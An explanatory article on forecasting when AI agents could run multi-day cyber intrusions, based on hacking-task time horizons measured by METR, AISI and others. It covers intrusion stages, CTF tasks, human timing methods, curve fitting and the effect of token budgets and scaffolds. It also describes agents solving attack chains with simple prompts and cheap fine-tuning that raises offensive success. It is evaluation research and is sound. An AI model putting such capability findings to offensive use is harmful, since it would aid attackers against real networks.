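# Forecasting When AI Agents Could Carry Out Multi-Day Cyber Intrusions from the Length of Hacking Tasks They Complete

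## What the forecast measures and what an intrusion involves

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. An agent with a command line and a target can hack. Since 2025, several groups have measured the difficulty of the hacking tasks agents can finish by how long a human expert needs for the same tasks. Agents have been finishing longer tasks, and this trend could be used to forecast when one could carry out an operation that takes experts days.

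The forecast is based on a model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model's fitted success rate equals a stated level. The model should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon and four times in five on tasks at its 80% horizon. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and a horizon means little unless its level is given.

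### Reading one time horizon

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, and newer models have long overtaken it. AISI specifies that the estimate applies to tasks similar to those in its suite, run in its own test setup with a token budget of at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task.

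The 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on this suite and under this cap, is 16 minutes. AISI ran the model on tasks of many lengths and used all the successes and failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The model still completes some longer tasks, but less often. Its chance of success is also not 80% on every 16-minute task. METR, the research non-profit that devised the measure, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one agent solved some tasks close to its 50% horizon every time, failed others every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

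AISI deliberately keeps the token budget low so that results stay comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. A real attacker could use as many tokens as they were willing to pay for.

The 16 minutes refer to the time a human needs for the task and do not directly measure how long an agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-minute task in a few minutes. An agent that works unattended for ten hours does not necessarily have a ten-hour horizon, because an expert might have done the same work in a few hours.

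The forecast uses the time humans need for a task as a proxy for its difficulty. Item response theory, the statistics exam designers use to place test-takers and questions on one scale, normally infers how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR replaced that inferred difficulty with human time, which people outside the field can understand but which tracks difficulty only loosely. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly and easily complete others that humans find hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed software tasks and found that a tenfold increase in human time can be a small step in difficulty for models on one part of the scale and a large one on another. A forecast that runs from minutes or hours up to days therefore has to assume something about how human time relates to difficulty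 at lengths where there are few tasks to check it on.

### Where the method came from

Kwa, West and colleagues, most of them at METR, introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They complained that models reached the top of each benchmark sooner than the last, and that no common scale connected a 2019 model, such as GPT-2, with a 2025 model. They used the time tasks take humans as that scale. They credit Richard Ngo with proposing the idea and mention similar concepts in the work of Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

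They assembled 170 tasks, including a three-second multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script and an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks while being timed. The researchers then ran models on the same tasks, fitted a curve of success against human time for each model, and plotted the models' 50% horizons against their release dates. They extended the trend until the horizon reached a month of work, which they set at 167 hours. The cyber forecast applies the same method to a different set of tasks.

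A hacking forecast needs a different set of tasks because time horizons do not carry over well from one kind of work to another. METR's suite contained some cybersecurity tasks, but mixed them with programming and machine learning tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method beyond software, and METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The horizon for software tasks could therefore be far from the horizon for hacking.

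The first cyber measurement came out in the same month. Sean Peters, a software engineer, ran it as a self-funded hobby project. He applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and extended the trend to a one-week horizon. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, followed in spring 2026. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus had ten offensive-security professionals calibrate the time estimates for a dataset of 291 tasks. The dataset's sources include all five of Peters's task sets and two collections of real software vulnerabilities that Peters had said in late 2025 he planned to add.

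AISI, the third group, made estimates in November 2025 and February 2026 using its own suite of tasks, and reported both in a May 2026 post. That post focuses on the 80% horizon, whereas Peters and Lyptus report the 50% horizon, so the figures are not comparable without conversion.

In the late 2025 note, Peters asked the question the forecast tries to answer, which is what it would take to reach hour-long intrusion chains and then day-long ones. Peters did not expect horizon plots to settle this, but valued them because policymakers can follow them. Peters also conceded that all the longer tasks in the first study were competition puzzles, which represent a narrow slice of real offensive work.

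### What an intrusion involves

An intrusion is a whole operation against a network, from first access to the attacker's goal. The usual reference for its parts is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE groups the behaviour by tactic, meaning the attacker's reason for an action.

In those terms, an operation typically starts with the attackers gathering information about the target (reconnaissance) and setting up what they need, such as servers and accounts. Then they get in, perhaps through a flaw in a public-facing program or with an employee's stolen password. The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they secure their foothold, look for higher permissions (privilege escalation), collect passwords and keys, map the surrounding network and move from one machine to the next (lateral movement). Finally, they carry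 out their goal, which may be to copy data out or to disrupt the victim's systems. The order is loose, because the attackers have to explore each new machine and may learn something there that sends them back to an earlier one.

Intruders also have to stay undetected throughout. ATT&CK used to cover this with a single tactic, "Defense Evasion". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), MITRE split it in April 2026 into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", which roughly means hiding from defences and disabling them. In October, the matrix for company systems had 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Shorter accounts of intrusions tend to leave stealth out. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the network, and none of them is stealth. Stealth is easy to omit because it constrains every other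 step and produces no separate result that a test could score.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task involves very little of this. AISI describes it as a challenge in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", a string that proves the break-in worked. In one CTF task that Peters used, the player attacks a service that stores keys and tracks them with a Bloom filter, a compact record that always matches a stored value but can also match a new one by mistake. The player must work out how the filter operates and find a published pair of inputs that collide in it. Once the player stores one of them, the service treats the other as already stored and grants administrator access. The first team to solve this in the original competition took about 7.5 hours.

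Those 7.5 hours are most of a working day, and the player spends all of them on one flaw in one program. There is no second machine, nobody is watching, and a wrong guess wastes only time. The player also knows that a flaw exists, which is a large hint. An intruder might spend the same 7.5 hours on a dozen easier problems without knowing in advance which of them have a solution.

Two jobs that take a human the same time can therefore differ considerably in difficulty for an agent, and it is not obvious which will be harder. Suppose an operation has ten stages and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, with one try per stage and independent outcomes. It would complete all ten about 11% of the time. Retries would raise that rate a lot, but on a live network a failed attempt can also alert someone.

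On the other hand, some of an intrusion's length comes from repetition. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, checking hundreds of machines for the same weakness makes an intrusion longer but no harder, and many copies of an agent could do it at once. An operation that takes experts a week might therefore require an agent with a time horizon well under a week.

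A cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack tests, comes closer to a real intrusion. *The Last Ones*, one of AISI's ranges, imitates a company network, and the agent tries to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, involving reconnaissance, stolen credentials, movement between machines and some reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to learn how it works). The agent earns credit for each milestone, so even a failed run shows how far it got. The token budget goes up to 100 million, forty times the cap used for the 16-minute figure.

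Ranges also simplify real intrusions, some more than others. The two that AISI was using in May 2026 were small, undefended networks on which the attacker already had initial access, so they left out the opening stages of an intrusion. A later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that its designers did not plant a route in. In May, AISI calculated time horizons only from the self-contained tasks because two ranges were too few to use, so the ranges can serve as a separate check on the forecast.

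### The forecast as a chain

Getting from hacking puzzles to a date takes five steps, each of which takes the one before it as given.

1. Experts solve the tasks against the clock, or someone estimates how long they would need, so that every task has a human length.
2. Agents attempt the same tasks. For each model the researchers fit a curve of success rate against human length and read off the time horizon.
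3. The researchers plot the horizons of the best models against release dates and fit an exponential trend. Its slope gives the doubling time, the number of months in which the best models' time horizon doubles.
4. The forecaster chooses a target duration, the number of hours of expert work that a multi-day intrusion amounts to.
5. The forecaster extends the trend until it reaches the target, and reads off the date.

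As a hypothetical example, if the horizon is one hour today and doubles every six months, it will reach a target of 40 hours after about 5.3 doublings, or about 32 months. If the experts who set the human times were slow, and every task really takes half as long as recorded, today's horizon is only 30 minutes and the forecast date moves back by one doubling time, or six months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because it changes the length of every doubling. With a doubling time of four months, the original one-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in about 21 months.

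AISI stops at the third step of the chain and warns that its exponential curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Peters goes on to forecast a date for a week-long horizon, but the week is not the measured length of any intrusion, and the fourth step is the part of the forecast least connected to the benchmarks. A week can also mean either 40 hours of skilled work or 168 hours on the calendar. The difference is about two doublings, which take a year in the invented example.

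## How human solve times are obtained

Fitting a curve of success against task length requires a human solve time for every task. Researchers can time experts on the task, ask someone to estimate how long it would take, or, if the task comes from a hacking competition, look up how long the first successful team took (the first-blood time). The cyber studies mix these sources, which are biased in different directions.

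### Timing experts

Kwa and colleagues, whose procedure the cyber studies copy, collected more than 800 timed attempts at their software tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. They left out failed attempts, though only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the two task sets that contained all the longer tasks.

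The recorded times are too short if the people who failed would mostly have needed longer than those who succeeded. The underestimate probably grows with difficulty, since only the strongest experts finish a hard task and have their times averaged. Some people give up for reasons unrelated to the task, though, so treating every failure as a very long solve would overcorrect.

Hourly pay could instead make the recorded times too long. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who worked on METR's largest task set, raises the worry that contractors have a financial reason to exaggerate how long they took.

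Timing is also expensive, especially for the long tasks that matter most to a multi-day forecast. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a recruitment notice from early 2026, offered security professionals up to $100 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $4,000. The attempt may well fail, and a usable average needs several successes.

### Estimating

Even Kwa and colleagues estimated the solve times for 21 tasks themselves. The HCAST contributor reran their analysis without those tasks and found that the trend hardly changed. This may be because METR's estimates were good, or because the estimated tasks were so hard that no model solved them, in which case a wrong time made little difference.

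If the second explanation is right, errors in recorded task lengths could still distort a cyber forecast made in 2026. Once a model succeeds at a task, an error in the task's recorded length directly affects the model's horizon. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt.

AISI says its estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too low because an estimator who has read the solution sees the approach that worked and has to imagine the failed attempts, which take up much of the time in hacking. But someone estimating outside their own specialism might easily overestimate the difficulty of a routine trick.

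Some estimates of human solve times are based on very little measurement, as in Peters's first study. He timed himself on some of the shortest tasks and estimated times for the rest of that set. For three other sets he started from a few reference times, had the model Claude Opus 4 estimate times for more tasks, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters, who is not a security professional, says he relied more on the AI as tasks got longer and more complex. He had hoped to collect submission times from competition websites instead, but most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible.

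### First-blood times

Only one of Peters's five task sets, CyBench, came with times from real competitors. Its 40 tasks come from professional-level competitions, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cybench* how they reconstructed the first-blood times (how long the first team took to solve each task) from public records.

The method for obtaining solve times varied by competition. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, showed when each team had solved each task but did not list first solves. The researchers therefore took the eight teams that had solved everything, counted from the start of the contest and kept the shortest time for each task. For SekaiCTF, they could count from when the organisers released each task. For two tasks from a Hong Kong contest, they had to guess. The organisers announced one solution 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. A new batch of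 tasks had come out at the four-hour mark and this one was labelled easy, so the researchers recorded 52 minutes. If the task had been available from the start, the real time was more than five times as long.

Even a perfectly recorded first-blood time is the fastest team's time, and the fastest of many teams is much faster than a typical expert. Suppose teams' solve times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of teams finishing within a factor of two of the median. The fastest of a thousand such teams would be roughly nine times as fast as the median team. First-blood times also depend on how many teams compete, so the same puzzle would tend to get a shorter time in a bigger contest. Among CyBench's sources, Hack The Box's contest drew 4,493 teams and GlacierCTF drew 831.

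Teamwork also distorts the record, making some times too short and others too long. If four people work together on one task for two hours, the record shows two hours, though the task may have taken eight hours of labour. If they take tasks one after another, a task they leave until the evening has the whole day added to its time. Recorded times also include any time the team spent asleep.

These errors probably do not cancel out. With thousands of teams competing, somebody starts an easy task at once and finishes it very quickly, so the recorded time is much too short for an ordinary professional. On a hard task, the recorded time can include hours the winners spent elsewhere, which can offset or outweigh their speed. First-blood times may therefore exaggerate the gap between easy and hard tasks, with easy tasks looking too short and the hardest ones about right or too long.

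For example, the Bloom-filter task from the previous section has a first-blood time of 7 hours and 34 minutes, counted from the task's release. Nobody outside the winning team knows when its members opened the task or how many of them worked on it, so the figure could represent two hours of work by one specialist or thirty hours of combined work by several people.

Competitions can produce better data than this. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses Hack The Box's own records from Cyber Apocalypse, a contest with 8,129 registered human teams. The previous year's contest supplied 17 of CyBench's 40 tasks. Hack The Box starts the clock when a participant first downloads a task's files or starts its server, and it reports the median participant's time. This removes most of the waiting before a participant starts and most of the dependence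 on the single fastest team. The median still covers only people who solved the task, so it shifts towards stronger players as tasks get harder.

With these records, Petrov and Volkov put the 50% horizon of the AI agents in the contest at about an hour. Peters, using estimates tied to first-blood times, got six minutes for the best models of the same spring. The way human solve times were measured can't account for the whole difference, because the contest's agents were more elaborate than Peters's simple scaffold, which also capped the number of actions per task. When Petrov and Volkov varied the top percentage of teams they counted as experts, the horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude. This supports a rough comparison, but estimates within an order of magnitude can still differ severalfold.

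### The timing data behind the three cyber studies

Peters used CyBench tasks as reference points when estimating times for the other two competition sets, so any bias in the first-blood times affects all 190 of his competition tasks, and nearly every task longer than a few minutes. In the comments under Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a reader objected that a first-blood time is that of the fastest solver in a group. Peters agreed, and thought this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much lower than METR's for software.

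The follow-up was meant to fix this. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-blood times where those existed. The study Lyptus later published used ten experts instead of one. The table compares the human times in the two studies. The Lyptus ranges come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of that study's results.

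| Task set | What the tasks are | Times in Peters's study | Peters's source | Times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Very short terminal commands | 1–30 seconds | Own estimates, some timed | 5 seconds–5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turning plain English into commands | 4 seconds–4 minutes | AI-assisted estimates | 9.5 seconds–18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Beginners' CTF tasks | 10 seconds–10 minutes | AI-assisted estimates | 4.5–41 minutes |
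| NYU CTF | University-level CTF tasks | 2 minutes–6 hours | AI-assisted estimates | 35 minutes–6.8 hours |
| CyBench | Professional-level CTF tasks | 2 minutes–25 hours | First-blood times | 37 minutes–6.3 hours |
| CVEBench | Exploiting known flaws in real web software | – | – | 2.4–4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Triggering known memory flaws in real programs | – | – | 2.8–6.5 hours |

In all five shared sets, the shortest time is longer in Lyptus than in Peters, by a factor of about 18 for CyBench. The longest CyBench time fell from 25 hours to 6.3. These changes would be expected if first-blood times exaggerate the spread between short and long tasks, but they are weak evidence of it because the shortest and longest tasks may differ between the two studies. Lyptus used 291 tasks from seven sets and Peters used 552 from five, so Lyptus must have left out many tasks. Lyptus either dropped the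 Bloom-filter task or gave it a time more than an hour below its first-blood time.

Ten professionals are a clear improvement on one software engineer with a chatbot. But Clark describes their work as calibrating estimates, which is different from solving every task against a clock. The recruitment notice asked for at least 6 to 12 hours' work, and 30 or more from people whose skills closely matched. If each of the ten worked thirty hours, they would have about an hour per task, but every task in CVEBench and CyberGym has a solve time of more than two hours. So many of the times are probably professional judgements, anchored by a smaller number of real attempts.

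AISI has the most direct measurements. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for those six. It acknowledges that different experts could have been faster or slower, and that a larger sample of long tasks might be easier or harder for models.

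Apart from the 25-hour first-blood time, none of the three studies has a human time above 12 hours. A forecaster estimating when AI agents could carry out a 40-hour operation therefore has no timed task of that length to use.

### Whose time should count

A task's solve time can depend heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore interprets a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little prior context could do in two hours. The people METR times are professionals with about five years' experience on average.

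That convention suits intrusions fairly well, since an outsider breaking into a company also starts with little knowledge of its network. It works less well for attackers who have spent years on the same product or kind of victim, because they more closely resemble METR's maintainers.

Solve times depend on skill as well as familiarity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is a small study of how people learn from CTF tasks. Among people who solved one particular task, beginners took three hours on average, intermediate players 1.7 hours and experts about 37 minutes. The groups were very small and their times varied a lot, but the fivefold gap between beginners and experts equals about 2.3 doublings of the horizon.

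Using novices as the yardstick would be hard in practice, though one could argue for it because much of the worry about AI and hacking concerns people who could not hack unaided. A trial by the research organisation RAND, commissioned by AISI, shows the difficulty. In the trial, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave 157 participants three attack chains, each a complete series of linked steps, between September 2025 and January 2026. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

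On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The completion effects were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the speed-ups. Like METR's averages, the speed comparison is flawed because it covers only people who finished. If AI helped weaker novices to finish at all, their slower times would hide part of the benefit. Half of the participants with AI access also ran into refusals, which got in their way.

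Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains within the eight hours allowed, with or without AI, so those chains have no usable novice solve time. The data show only that most people would need more than eight hours, and some might never finish. Expert times are more practical because they are available for many more tasks.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person intervened only when processes hung. In one case, a model saved time by building on progress that a different model had left on the target.

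That result shows a good deal about what novices can now do, but little about time horizons. The hour is how long the agent ran, and the eight hours were a time limit for people, most of whom did not finish. Neither figure measures how long an expert would need for the same chain.

### How a timing error moves the forecast

Suppose every recorded time is too short by the same factor k, so that a task recorded as one hour really takes a typical expert k hours. Every model's horizon is then too short by k as well. On a logarithmic scale the whole trend line moves up by the same amount, its slope stays as it was, and so does the doubling time. The date at which the horizon reaches a fixed target moves earlier by

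D × log₂ k,

where D is the doubling time.

The earlier example assumed a one-hour horizon that doubles every six months towards a 40-hour target. If the human solve times were too short by a factor of four, today's true horizon would be four hours. That is two doublings, so the forecast date would be 12 months closer. A factor of 5 to 18, the gap between METR's maintainers and contractors, would move the date by 14 to 25 months.

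This correction applies only if 40 hours is how long the intrusion would take a typical expert. If the forecaster uses an elite team's time for the intrusion, and the task times also come from elite performers, k cancels out and the forecast date does not change. The task times and the intrusion time must be based on the same kind of person.

Errors in human solve times that vary randomly from task to task generally bias the 80% horizon down, and bias the 50% horizon up for the most capable models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). These errors place some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones, so success appears to decline more gradually with task length than it really does. The flatter curve falls below 80% at a shorter task length and, for a model that still solves most of the longest tasks, reaches 50%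 at a longer one.

Errors that affect only one end of the scale are the most damaging, because they change the doubling time. Suppose one model has a recorded horizon of one hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of four hours. The horizon has doubled every six months, and at that rate it will reach 40 hours in about 20 months. If the one-hour times are right but the four-hour tasks really take eight hours, the doubling time is four months and 40 hours is only about nine months away. If the four-hour tasks really take two hours, the doubling time is a year and 40 hours is about 52 months away. A twofold error in the long tasks alone can therefore make the forecast date about 11 months earlier or 32 months later.

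Something like this may have happened with software tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real fixes to open-source programs, and its times are estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect the estimates understate how long a contractor would need, especially for the easier fixes. Underestimating the times for easier fixes makes the older models' horizons too short, so growth since then looks faster than it was.

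The human solve times in the cyber studies could be wrong for either short or long tasks. If CyBench's first-blood times are too short mainly for easy tasks, Peters's doubling time is also too short. In AISI's suite, the times are less certain for long tasks, and the newest models' horizons depend on six of these. A few dozen more expert attempts at those six would probably improve the forecast more than the same number spread over the rest of the suite.

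## From success rates to a time horizon

Once every task has a human solve time, researchers run a model on the tasks, score each attempt as a pass or fail, and fit a curve to the results. Hacking tasks suit this scoring because the agent either recovers the flag or doesn't. Kwa and colleagues used some software tasks with graded scores, which they converted to passes and fails by setting a threshold at roughly human performance.

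### The fitted curve

The curve is a logistic function, the usual choice for outcomes that can only be yes or no:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

- t is the human solve time of a task.
- P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task of that length.
- H is the model's 50% horizon, in the same units as t.
- b is the steepness, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

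The quantity log₂ H − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. It is zero when t equals H, so P is then 1/2 for any b. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−b). If b is 0.6, that factor is 0.55, and the success rate falls from 50% at H to 35% at twice H and 23% at four times H.

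The formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption for METR's software tasks and fitted a curve whose slope could vary with the data. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models. The flexible curve changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Hacking tasks might show a similar plateau in difficulty at other lengths, or none, but this result is a reason for some caution about a 16-minute horizon on any suite.

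### The 80% horizon

To find the 80% horizon, set P(t) to 0.8. Then exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)) must equal 1/4, so b(log₂ H − log₂ t) equals ln 4, and

t = H × 2^(−ln 4 / b).

With b = 0.6, ln 4 / b is 2.31 doublings, and 2^(−2.31) is about 0.2, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours, for example, has an 80% horizon of about one hour. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.54 and 0.69. With b = 0.6, the same algebra gives a 95% horizon of about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon, though Kwa and colleagues thought their data too limited to measure success rates that high with confidence.

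This allows a rough conversion between the cyber studies. AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would correspond to a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes, if success rates fall as steeply with task length on hacking tasks as on METR's software tasks. Clark quotes Lyptus's 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On the same assumption, their 80% horizons would be about 30 to 50 minutes.

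The conversion depends on the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes the large gap between METR's two horizons, with the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon. If success decayed with a fixed half-life, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon.

METR's original method gives each model its own b. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single b shared by all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. If b is shared, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and both horizons double at the same rate.

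### From passes and fails to a horizon

Suppose an agent attempts six hacking tasks five times each, with the invented results below.

| Human solve time | Successes in five attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 71% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 57% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 43% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 29% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 18% |

For any pair of values H and b, the curve gives a probability for each of the 30 outcomes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole set of results. A computer searches for the pair that makes this product largest, here H = 85 minutes and b = 0.6. The agent's 50% horizon is 85 minutes and its 80% horizon is 17 minutes.

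The curve correctly implies a total of 15 successes, but it fits several of the individual tasks badly. For example, the agent always solves the four-hour task and never solves the two-hour one. Real results show a similar pattern. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model passed every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Something other than length, such as whether the model knows a particular technique, decides many of the outcomes.

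A fifth attempt at the same task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one, though repeats still help to average out luck. Peters ran one attempt per task in the first study and planned three to five for the follow-up. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight. AISI averages its capture-the-flag scores over ten attempts for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for models from GPT-5 onwards.

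Tasks can also be so similar that they amount to one task counted several times. Kwa and colleagues group such tasks into families and divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task in a family of four therefore counts half as much as a task that is alone in its family.

### The uncertainty band

A different selection of tasks would have given a different horizon. Researchers estimate how different by resampling their data, a technique called the bootstrap. In the invented example, they would draw six tasks at random from the six, allowing repeats, so some tasks could appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn task, they would draw five attempts in the same way, then refit the curve and record the horizon. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the band.

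AISI does this with 1,000 resamples of tasks and attempts, and its chart shows the central 50% and 95% of the results. Kwa and colleagues use 10,000 resamples and also resample task families.

In the example, a single task can change the estimates a lot. Without the four-hour task, the 50% horizon halves to 42 minutes, but the 80% horizon rises from 17 minutes to 31 because success on the remaining tasks falls much more steeply with length. A resample that included the four-hour task twice and missed the eight-hour one would give an almost flat curve and an absurd 50% horizon of tens of thousands of hours. Single tasks matter less in real suites, which have many more tasks. But if few of those tasks are long, the upper end of the band can still be very high, while the many short tasks limit how low the lower end can go.

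The band accounts for chance variation in which tasks were sampled and how attempts turned out, but not for errors in the human solve times, a curve of the wrong shape, or the choice of token budget and scaffold. Any of these could move the estimate outside the band.

### The token budget

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to solving it, so the token budget affects every success rate and hence the horizon. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex 2 million tokens per task for the 3.1-hour figure. With 10 million, its 50% horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Raising the budget alone therefore added about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus estimated for recent models.

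The larger budget may not explain all of the improvement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the larger-budget run as a rerun of the model's failures, a detail missing from The Decoder's account. If that description is right, the comparison mixes the effect of a larger budget with that of a second attempt, because the model kept any successes it owed to luck and retried any tasks it had failed by bad luck.

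The second attempt alone could raise the estimated horizon a lot. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 29% of the time at a given task length has a 50% chance of at least one success in two attempts. With b = 0.6, that length is about 2.8 times the original horizon, so retrying every failure would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to 8.6 hours with no increase in the budget. The true effect is probably much smaller, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Rerunning every task at 10 million tokens, including those the model had already solved, would give a cleaner comparison.

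The 10.5-hour figure also comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, since the longest task in the Lyptus study takes 6.8 hours. It is reasonable evidence that the larger budget helped considerably, but weaker evidence that the horizon is ten hours in particular.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, measured the effect of the token budget. It let each attempt run to 50 million tokens and counted how many had succeeded by each point along the way, which avoids the problem of second attempts. Every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The agents needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. Even at the 50-million limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive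 less than $60, which is little to a serious attacker.

AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. With b = 0.6, that rise on the same tasks is equivalent to an elevenfold increase in the horizon. The effect may be specific to hacking, since AISI notes that METR's results suggest some software tasks don't benefit from large token budgets in the same way.

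AISI nevertheless caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates horizons. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because the fit requires some failures. The cap makes models fail some tasks that they could do with more tokens. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, but solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap.

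A time horizon measured under a token cap partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the cap probably also hides some of the progress between generations.

### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

The scaffold matters for similar reasons, since a better one can stop an agent from losing track of its work or repeating a failed command. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its horizon estimates and says this also lowers success rates. Peters listed tests with more elaborate scaffolds, in the style of Claude Code, only as a stretch goal for the follow-up.

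Attackers can change the setup that evaluators used. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, improved an agent's performance on the beginner-level tasks of InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to a baseline success rate of 58%. This took eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost less than $36. A 40% relative gain would bring the success rate to about 81%, which corresponds to nearly two doublings of the horizon on a curve with b = 0.6.

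That conversion gives a high estimate, because the gain was largest where the agent could try again after a failure, and a horizon normally describes a single attempt. The agent also ran on a fairly weak model with a lot of room to improve, and a frontier model that already solves nearly all of the beginners' tasks could not gain 40% on them. Still, the improvement cost so little that a published horizon is better read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

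How much repeated attempts help depends on why the first one failed. If attempts were independent, the agent in the invented example would have a 94% chance of solving the two-hour task at least once in five tries and a 63% chance of solving the eight-hour one, but it solved neither. More attempts help with tasks the agent sometimes gets right, such as the one-hour task it solved once in five, but not with tasks it cannot do. The target must also allow retries. An attacker can analyse a private copy of a program as often as they like, but might get only one try at a live login page before being locked out.

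### Contamination

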